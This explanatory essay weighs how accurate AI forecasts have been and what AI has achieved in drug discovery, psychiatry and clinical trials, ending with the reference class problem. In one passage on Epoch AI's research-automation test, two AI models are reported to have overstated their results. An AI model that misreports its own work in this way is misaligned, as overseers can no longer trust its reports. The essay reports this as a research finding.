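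A self-driving car that handles ordinary traffic well can still fail in a rare situation, and a single accident can halt a company's operations. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the next year.

Driverless taxis operate commercially in a growing number of American cities in late 2026, but they provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The typical forecast for 2027 from the institute's panel of more than 330 experts on AI was 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who works with the institute, expected it to double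 each year, reaching only 2.2%. He thought the other panellists had underrated the work of "going from city to city and dealing with regulation after regulation".

### School mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on several standard tests. One of them, MATH, consists of competition problems for school pupils. At the time, the best program solved 6.9% of the problems. Forecasters expected that to rise to 12.7% a year later and 52% by mid-2025.

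AI reached about 50% accuracy on the MATH dataset within the first year, according to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, a gain that forecasters had expected to take nearly four years. By the start of 2025 the record was 94.8%, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question Barnett (2021) posted on the forecasting site Metaculus. Steinhardt, who hired the forecasters, had expected even slower progress than they did. He then published his own forecasts for July 2023, which were much more accurate. The MATH result was close to the middle of the range he had considered possible.

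A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament. Some were subject experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows how likely each group considered four AI results that later happened.

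| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four surprises are stronger evidence than one, although these four are not independent, because better language models help with all of them. Even if the four results always came together, the chance of seeing them all could be no higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% in the superforecasters' predictions and 8.6% in the experts'. Both groups had almost certainly underestimated AI.

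The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy. The experts thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. So they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Still, across all the questions, most of them would have been more accurate if they had extended the current trend, or even predicted no change.

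Some groups' forecasts have been closer. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected nine of the survey's milestones to have happened by early 2023, and ten had. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress, forecast how AI would advance in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their typical answers with the results. The typical forecast was that AI would solve 40% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard questions with answers a computer can check, and it solved 40.7%. The typical forecast was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills and 7 points too high on a test of fixing real software.

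### The fall of famous problems in 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and until this year people had solved only one. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving another, perhaps within a year and a half. That June the institute's president said that AI was still "very far away" from making a serious contribution to any of them.

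LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reported that the typical expert on its panel saw a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Doubters argued that the problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that people had solved only one in 25 years. Some of them were taking the outside view, a known technique of good forecasting. A prediction market that summer gave AI a 31% chance of solving one before 2030, according to the page *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030*.

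OpenAI, a rival of Hassabis's company, solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026, about two months after the period in his prediction ended. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters, asked afterwards, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

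On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, which found no error.

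Some of the low forecasts may turn out to be correct on a technicality. Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2% because the Clay institute recognises a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication. Under those rules he will probably be right, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. His 2% would have badly misled anyone who took it as an estimate of what AI could do. The superforecasters' 10% is harder to excuse this way, because they were asked about a solution rather than a prize.

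In October OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a computer must set switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps for n switches. Under the hypothesis, faster methods could exist, but their time would still multiply by some fixed factor with each added switch. The new method beats that limit because the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the number of switches.

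Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast for this. But in 2019 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams put the chance that the hypothesis was true at 70%, so he would have been only mildly surprised to learn that it was false. Experts failed to foresee who would find this out, and when.

### Dated claims by company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, but he did not say whose code. A month later Google, which uses such tools more than most companies, said AI's share of its new code was well over 30%. In October Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. But most people would take "the code" to mean programming in general, and by that reading he missed both dates.

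AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that scores well-known predictions, also counts this one as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had settled five forecasts and found only one correct, on the Olympiad gold medal. The failures include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general. Its verdict on Altman also seems harsh, because he had said only that this "may" happen, and many programmers did begin handing tasks to agents in 2025.

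In October 2025 OpenAI set itself two goals for automating its own work: an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An automated intern that fails at about half of such tasks may still be useful, so the claim is reasonable. But OpenAI had never published what would count as meeting the goal, and it judged the result itself.

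Two outside tests suggest that the second goal is much harder. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Neither model had been exposed to the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

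*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the other test, which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge other attempts at it harshly.

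AI agents have become better at long tasks. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports that this length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but METR is independent of the company.

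| Prediction | Who and when | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer as world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Kept late |
| An important new theorem by computer | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | Kept late |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Only a minority, then and now | Missed |
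| A machine as intelligent as an average person | Minsky (disputed), 1970 | 1978 | Nothing close | Missed |
| AI better than radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Better or equal on some narrow tasks; record numbers in training | Missed |
| Self-driving cars for ordinary people | Brin, 2012 | 2017 | Public service in part of Phoenix in 2020 | Kept late |
| A million robotaxis | Musk, April 2019 | 2020 | None | Missed |
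| A Millennium problem solved | Hassabis, January 2025 | July 2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 | Kept late, by a rival |
| 90% of code written by AI | Amodei, March 2025 | September 2025 | True of some AI companies, not in general | Missed |
| An automated research intern | OpenAI, October 2025 | September 2026 | About half of short research tasks done unaided | Kept, by OpenAI's own judgement |
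| An automated AI researcher | OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 | – | Still open |

### Does it matter who checks the result?

These cases suggest that forecasts are too low when a computer can check the result, and too high when success depends on the physical world, institutions or people's willingness to adopt something. A plausible reason is that when a computer can check answers immediately, a program can try millions of them and learn from the results. Cancer treatments can't be tested that quickly or in such numbers, and a program can't practise persuading regulators in the same way.

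The 2022 tournament is the best evidence for the rule because the same people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and were too optimistic about hydrogen plants. Comparing the other forecasts is less fair, since the low ones came mostly from outsiders with nothing to sell, while many of the high ones came from company leaders such as Musk.

But several cases break the rule:

- **Chess and theorems.** A computer can check both, yet Simon and Newell were about thirty years too early. Being able to check an answer helps only if the machine is fast enough to learn from a great many attempts.
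- **Altered images.** Steinhardt's forecasters also predicted how well programs would recognise pictures that someone had subtly changed to fool them. A computer scores this test too, but progress was slower than they expected.
- **Revenue.** The 421 forecasters thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning at a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The true figure was $30.4 billion, even though revenue depends on adoption. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion.
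- **Forecasting itself.** The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen was much closer. In results published this month, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professionals ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin that could easily be chance. Many of the questions in such contests are about politics and society, where only events can settle the answer.

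The revenue figure suggests a better version of the rule, which is that adoption is slow mainly when many parties must give permission or someone has to build something. A person can use a chatbot by opening a web page, but a hospital that wants to replace a radiologist needs regulators, insurers and doctors to agree. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule less well, because programmers can adopt a tool almost as easily as anyone else, but he was still too early.

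In its newest forecasts, made in April and May 2026, the expert panel predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete four times in five by the end of the year. The typical answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey had closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). So the experts' forecasts still seem too low for tasks of this kind.

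According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the same experts typically expect AI to outperform most professionals at desk work by about 2050, and most of the panel's forecasts are for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predict. In mathematics, the company leaders have recently been more accurate. Medicine is different because a treatment has to work in patients and pass through many institutions before reaching them. The institute reports in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* that the panel, when asked to imagine rapid progress in AI, predicted a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Judging by radiology and self-driving cars, that forecast is more likely to be too high than too low.

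## What has AI delivered in medicine so far, and which steps can it shorten?

By late 2026 the FDA had approved no drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). But it had approved new uses for older drugs that AI helped identify. In early 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to propose baricitinib, an arthritis tablet, for Covid-19. Another company, BioXcel, says AI led it to try a hospital sedative on agitated patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The FDA approved both uses in 2022. Doctors already knew much about the safety of both drugs, which saved years of work. The sedative calms patients for some hours but does not treat the underlying illness.

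### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Most discussions of AI-designed drugs start from a count that Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024. They reviewed the projects of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015. Twenty-one of the 24 with a Phase 1 result had succeeded (about 87%), as had 4 of the 10 with a Phase 2 result (40%), according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

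BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites industry average success rates from the data firm PitchBook of 40% to 65% for Phase 1 and 29% for Phase 2. AI drugs seem to be ahead in both phases, but only the Phase 1 lead is convincing. If each of the 24 AI drugs in Phase 1 had a 65% chance of success, the top of the industry range, the chance of 21 or more succeeding would be about 1 in 75. If each of the 10 in Phase 2 had a 29% chance, the chance of 4 or more succeeding would be about 1 in 3.

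*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why AI might help in Phase 1 but not in Phase 2. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how their bodies absorb it and get rid of it. Phase 2 tests the theory of the disease, because a well-made molecule won't help patients if it acts on the wrong target. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues doubt that AI deserves credit even for Phase 1 results, because most AI companies work on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the drug.

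A newer count gave similar results. In May 2026 IQVIA compared small companies that use AI with other small companies. This is fairer because a small firm with one drug has a strong motive to keep it going. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase 1, well above the rate for their peers, but they did no better in Phase 2. Too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse. The sample is small, and most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so Bender's objection still applies.

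In Chancellor's figures for all drugs, 47% of programmes pass Phase 1 and 6.7% eventually win approval. If 75% passed Phase 1 and the later odds stayed the same, 10.6% would win approval. That would be a valuable gain for a drug company, but about nine out of ten drugs would still fail.

Rentosertib, made by Insilico Medicine, is the best test case so far for a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs and patients typically die within a few years. Insilico's software picked out a protein called TNIK as a cause of the scarring, and a second program designed a molecule to block it. In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The amount of air they could force out in one breath rose by 98.4 ml on the highest single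 dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a report by the Beijing hospital that led the trial. The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver tests.

Existing drugs only slow the loss of lung capacity, so an increase would be remarkable. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. Another drug for the same disease, pamrevlumab, did well in a trial of 103 patients and then failed in a larger one in 2023. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The trial began in September, and the main results are due in October 2029.

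Zasocitinib, a tablet for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. It also beat deucravacitinib, an approved tablet that blocks the same protein, with completely clear skin in 36.5% of patients compared with 13.9% (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

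If the FDA approves the drug, many people will exaggerate by calling it the first AI-designed drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, already knew which protein it wanted to block, and used both machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research told the trade magazine PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

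| Drug | Illness | AI's part | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to design the molecule | Phase 3 succeeded; FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Target and molecule | In Phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | In two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Dropped after weak results |
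| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Target | Failed in an early trial |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Target | Failed in Phase 2 |

The drug failures in the table are mostly in line with Phase 2 statistics. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts the ALS drug among several high-profile setbacks. Companies sometimes learn from a competitor's failure, as when Exscientia stopped work on a drug after a rival's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

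Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded to turn AlphaFold into medicines, has yet to announce a first trial. In 2025 Hassabis said it would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and good laboratory results in cancer and immune diseases, but its first drugs were still moving "towards clinical trials". Hassabis missed his original date. A year's delay is ordinary in this industry, but it is a tenth of the time he allowed for curing all disease, which he expects by about 2035.

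General-purpose AI models have now started on the earliest step of drug development. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its models had designed new proteins meant to bind to five chosen targets, with specialised biology models supplying some of the sequences and helping to choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a summary by the news site UA.News, which is more than enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs cheaply. But binding is only the start of making a drug, and nobody has yet shown that these proteins are safe or treat anything.

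### What AI has done in psychiatry

Psychiatrists choose among antipsychotics largely by trial and error, so a program that predicted who would respond to which drug would help immediately, even without a new drug. Chekroud and colleagues tested such programs in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024), using data on about 1,500 patients with schizophrenia from five antipsychotic trials. A model trained on some of the patients in one trial predicted fairly well how others in that trial would do, but it did no better than chance on patients from a different trial. Training on four trials and predicting the fifth didn't help either.

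The models had probably learned quirks of a particular trial, such as which patients its hospitals admitted. Most published models have been given only the easier test, so their reported accuracy is little guide to how they would work in a new clinic. Prediction may still be possible. In 2016 Chekroud trained a model on the STAR\*D trial that was right about 60% of the time for some patients in another depression trial, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to settle which drug a doctor should prescribe. These models used routine clinical information, and models with richer data might do better.

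Mindstrong, Thomas Insel's company after he left Google, tried to supply such data from how people type and scroll on their phones. It raised about $160 million. Its best-known study found that phone use could predict scores on tests of memory and attention, but the study had only 27 participants, about as many as the brain-scanning studies whose findings later failed to hold up. The company closed without showing that its measurements improved anyone's treatment.

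The evidence for chatbots is better. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, depressed participants improved by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. The effect size was more than 0.8, nearly three times the average for antidepressants.

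That comparison favors the chatbot because people on a waiting list, unlike patients on placebo, know they are getting nothing and may put off helping themselves until their turn comes. A fairer trial would give the comparison group something as engaging as Therabot but without the therapy. The researchers also read the conversations and had to step in 15 times because a user seemed to be in danger and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had said. Still, the trial suggests that a useful "AI coach", which Amodei's essay predicted, is plausible.

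Woebot, an earlier therapy chatbot, shut down in June 2025 even though about 1.5 million people had tried it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Woebot mostly followed scripts written in advance, and the FDA had not yet worked out how to judge chatbots that compose their own answers. Meanwhile, people could discuss their troubles with general-purpose chatbots that nobody had authorised as therapy.

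AI has contributed little to psychiatric drugs so far. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes DSP-1181, a drug candidate for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed by Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo. The companies said they found it in under a year instead of the usual four and a half. It acts on a serotonin receptor, much as older drugs do. They dropped it after Phase 1, although it seemed safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cites it as proof that fast discovery does not guarantee progress in patients.

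Ulotaront got further. Researchers found it with a system that films mice and uses machine learning to compare their behaviour with that of mice on known psychiatric drugs. In a four-week trial of 245 patients with schizophrenia, symptom scores fell by 17.2 points on ulotaront and 9.7 on placebo. But two Phase 3 trials failed in July 2023. In one, scores fell by 16.9 or 19.6 points on ulotaront, depending on the dose, and by 19.3 on placebo. Another company, Otsuka, kept testing the drug for depression and anxiety.

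Some companies have used AI to choose patients rather than drugs. Alto Neuroscience tested its drug ALTO-100 in people with depression and poor memory because its analysis had identified them as likely to respond. In October 2024, the company announced that the drug had not beaten placebo in a trial of 301 adults.

### How long each step takes

A new drug usually passes through the steps below. The times for the three phases are the FDA's.

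| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years |
| Safety tests in animals | About a year |
| Phase 1, in 20 to 100 people | Several months |
| Phase 2, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years |
| FDA review | 8 to 12 months |

AI has clearly shortened the first step, finding a candidate drug. Insilico says it now takes an average of 12 to 18 months, and only 60 to 200 compounds made, to reach a molecule fit for animal safety tests. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that rentosertib took about 18 months to go from target to candidate. The drug's Phase 3 trial alone will take about twice as long.

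Even the longest times in the table for the three phases and the review add up to less than eight years, but the median for clinical development was 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Much of the difference is waiting. Companies pause between trials to study results, find money and prepare the next one, and recruiting patients alone took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. The article, written by an IQVIA executive, suggests AI could cut these delays by finding suitable patients and preparing the next trial before the last one ends. IQVIA sells such services, but the idea is sensible and needs no breakthrough in biology.

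Suppose a drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, and laboratory work takes up 40% of that, or 4.8 years. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, it will take about half a year. The other 7.2 years don't change, so the whole process takes about 7.7 years, which is only about 1.6 times faster. Even if the laboratory work were instant, the process would still take 7.2 years.

The real saving may be smaller. If clinical development takes the recent median of 10 years and follows 4 years of laboratory work, the same tenfold speed-up shortens the path from 14 years to 10.4. A new drug on that schedule would have to enter Phase 1 now to reach patients before Amodei's deadline in November 2036. The saving depends mostly on whether AI can shorten the trials. If, besides the faster laboratory work, the trials and review in the 12-year example took half as long, the total would be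 4.1 years, which would leave time for several attempts within a decade.

### Faster laboratories and fewer drugs

Laboratories have become much faster before without producing more drugs for the money. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of about eightyfold. The paper calls this *Eroom's law*, with "Eroom" being "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

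During those decades chemists learned to make about 800 times as many compounds a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell and colleagues suggested several reasons why these advances did not help. A new drug has to improve on the good older ones, which are now cheap. Regulators ask for more evidence after every safety scandal. Companies hired too many people when profits were high. They also came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein in a dish, which may predict results in patients less well than the older practice of testing fewer compounds in whole animals.

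The last reason matters most for AI. Scannell and a colleague, Jim Bosley, later calculated that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times more compounds. If a company uses AI to make more molecules for poorly chosen targets, Eroom's law suggests it will mostly get more failures. An AI that predicted which targets matter in people would directly address the poor choice of targets.

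The decline described by Eroom's law stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of this to better information, including human genetics, and to a shift towards rare diseases, where companies can run smaller trials. The measure also counts drugs rather than their benefits, so a cure for hepatitis C counts the same as another blood-pressure tablet.

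### Amodei's reply

Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and the arithmetic supports this. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, the number of patients in each group must be roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size. That is about 178 patients per group for an effect size of 0.3, the average for antidepressants, and 16 per group for an effect size of 1.0.

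Imatinib, the leukaemia drug that Insel and Scolnick admired, shows how quickly a very effective drug can be approved. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on an adequate dose. The FDA approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. The Covid-19 vaccines, Amodei's example, took even less time.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis tablet, is a less encouraging case. About 70% of patients were clear or almost clear on the drug, compared with 12% on placebo, so a trial with a dozen patients per group would probably have been enough to show that it works. Takeda, which now owns the drug, ran trials with nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA's decision will come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound. The trials were large partly for commercial reasons, since doctors and insurers want to know whether a drug beats its rivals.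 But people may take a psoriasis tablet for decades, so regulators also want to know about rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. International guidelines ask companies to test a drug meant for long-term use in about 1,500 people, at least 100 of them for a year.

The leukaemia patients had a deadly disease and few alternatives, so regulators could accept more uncertainty. Most people with depression or schizophrenia are more like the psoriasis patients, because they have other drugs and may take a new one for years. Severe depression that no treatment has relieved might be an exception.

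Amodei also pointed out that AI could run many projects at once. That helps less when researchers need the result of one trial to design the next. The projects would also compete for the same patients, and recruitment is already slow.

His best argument is that AI could improve the disease models researchers use to test their ideas, so that fewer drugs fail in people. Human genetics suggests how much this might help. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel and colleagues, 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to approval if their target had a genetic link to the disease. The difference was greatest in Phases 2 and 3, where AI-designed drugs have not yet shown an advantage.

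If genetic support did as much for psychiatry, it would raise the approval rate from 8.8% to about 23%. The gain could be smaller, because the advantage was largest for rare inherited diseases, where one gene causes most of the harm, and because no drug based on the new risk genes for schizophrenia has yet reached patients. An AI that could trace how those genes cause the illness would do what Amodei has in mind, and it would matter far more than designing molecules faster.

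### Would it work for depression and schizophrenia?

Both illnesses make trials harder, and a better molecule only partly solves the problem. Patients on placebo improve a lot and unpredictably. They improved by 9.7 points in ulotaront's first trial and by 19.3 in a later one, a difference larger than the benefit of most antipsychotics over placebo. A drug with an effect size of 1.0 would still show a clear benefit, so Amodei's argument holds here, but no psychiatric drug has come near that effect size in large placebo-controlled trials.

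Symptom ratings add error because two doctors may score the same patient differently. If inconsistent ratings reduce a drug's effect size from a true 0.5 to a measured 0.4, the trial needs 100 patients per group instead of 64. AI could soon reduce this error by scoring recorded interviews the same way every time. It would not remove the placebo response, because patients who hope to get better would still report feeling better.

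AI can do least to shorten the wait to see whether patients relapse. A trial of a few weeks can show that a drug eases symptoms, but to show a cure, researchers have to keep following patients after treatment stops. *Antipsychotic drugs versus placebo for relapse prevention in schizophrenia* (Leucht and colleagues, 2012) combined 65 trials in patients who were stable on a drug. Within a year, 64% of those who switched to placebo had relapsed, compared with 27% of those who stayed on treatment. So about a third of patients stay well for a year without a drug. If a new treatment cut the relapse rate after stopping from 64% to 10%, a trial with a few dozen patients could show it, but the trial would take a year, and researchers would have to follow the patients for several more years before anyone could call the treatment a cure. Trials in depression may have to run longer, because episodes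 often come years apart.

Doctors avoided such waits for HIV once they could measure the amount of virus in the blood. They could then see within weeks whether a drug was working, without waiting for patients to fall ill or die. A similar biomarker would shorten psychiatric trials more than any improvement in drug design, and Amodei expects AI to help find better ways of measuring the brain. But researchers would first have to follow patients for years to show that those whose marker returns to normal stay well.

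## How much weight should a present claim about AI and science get?

The base rate for Dario Amodei's forecast about mental illness depends on which forecasts we compare it with. Compared with other promised cures, it looks very unlikely to come true, because psychiatry's leaders have failed to deliver nearly every scientific breakthrough they promised. It looks much more likely compared with forecasts about computers, since a panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in that field correct. If AI resembles electricity, it will very probably transform medicine, but over several decades.

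Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose a doctor wants to estimate the chance that a woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 90. Women, smokers and marathon runners all have different survival rates. The doctor could look only at women who do both, but the more closely a group matches the patient, the fewer people it contains, and nobody matches her exactly.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this difficulty also affect the rivals to the frequency definition of probability, although people usually treat it as a problem for that definition. One rival is the view that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something. Someone who says that 10% is just a personal opinion still has to decide which past cases should shape it.

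Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical methods can keep the reference class problem small for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An investor who follows thousands of drug programmes can check whether those given a 9% chance succeed about 9% of the time, but Amodei's forecast can't be checked this way because it will come true or fail only once.

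### Reference class tennis

In October 2005 the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list about whether past cases could be used to forecast when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation was similar enough to support such an outside view, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson (2005) replied within hours by proposing a class for such claims, made up of the occasions when somebody predicted an event and said that nothing earlier resembled it.

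Hanson's reply is clever, and psychiatry offers some examples. Insel and Scolnick admitted in 2006 that cures like imatinib were rare, but thought new research tools had changed the odds. Nobody seems to have counted how often claims that the odds have changed come true, but some do. People who expected a Covid-19 vaccine to be developed several times faster than any earlier vaccine were right.

In a later essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky explains when he thinks the outside view works. Someone guessing when they will finish their Christmas shopping does best to ask when they finished last year, because the planning fallacy makes detailed plans too optimistic. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, because the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other.

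Yudkowsky thinks forecasts about AI fail this test, so each side picks the reference class that suits it. A commenter called taw put belief in an AI-driven transformation among beliefs in "a new world, be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Hanson compared AI to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, after each of which growth became much faster, and calculated that the next such change would bring an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have used the origin of life as his own comparison. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and preferred to make weak, vague predictions based on causes.

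Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the argument. He suggested that each side check how well people had done in the past when they reasoned with the same concepts. That is good advice, and the psychiatric promises pass Yudkowsky's test fairly well. They concern the same few illnesses, came from the same sort of people, and in many cases failed for similar reasons. A promise based on today's AI tools could reasonably be grouped with them. Amodei's forecast shares most of these features, but he expects AI rather than people to do the research.

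Robert Felix, the first director of the NIMH, took an outside view of the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s. Psychiatrists had already welcomed shock treatment, insulin and lobotomy as the answer. "One thing after another was going to cure all kinds of ills", he recalled in a 1975 interview that Harrington quotes. He had therefore approached the drugs cautiously, which he now thought was a mistake. From the earlier failures, one could have correctly predicted that the drugs would not cure schizophrenia, but not that they would clearly beat placebo in the large trial the NIMH published in 1964.

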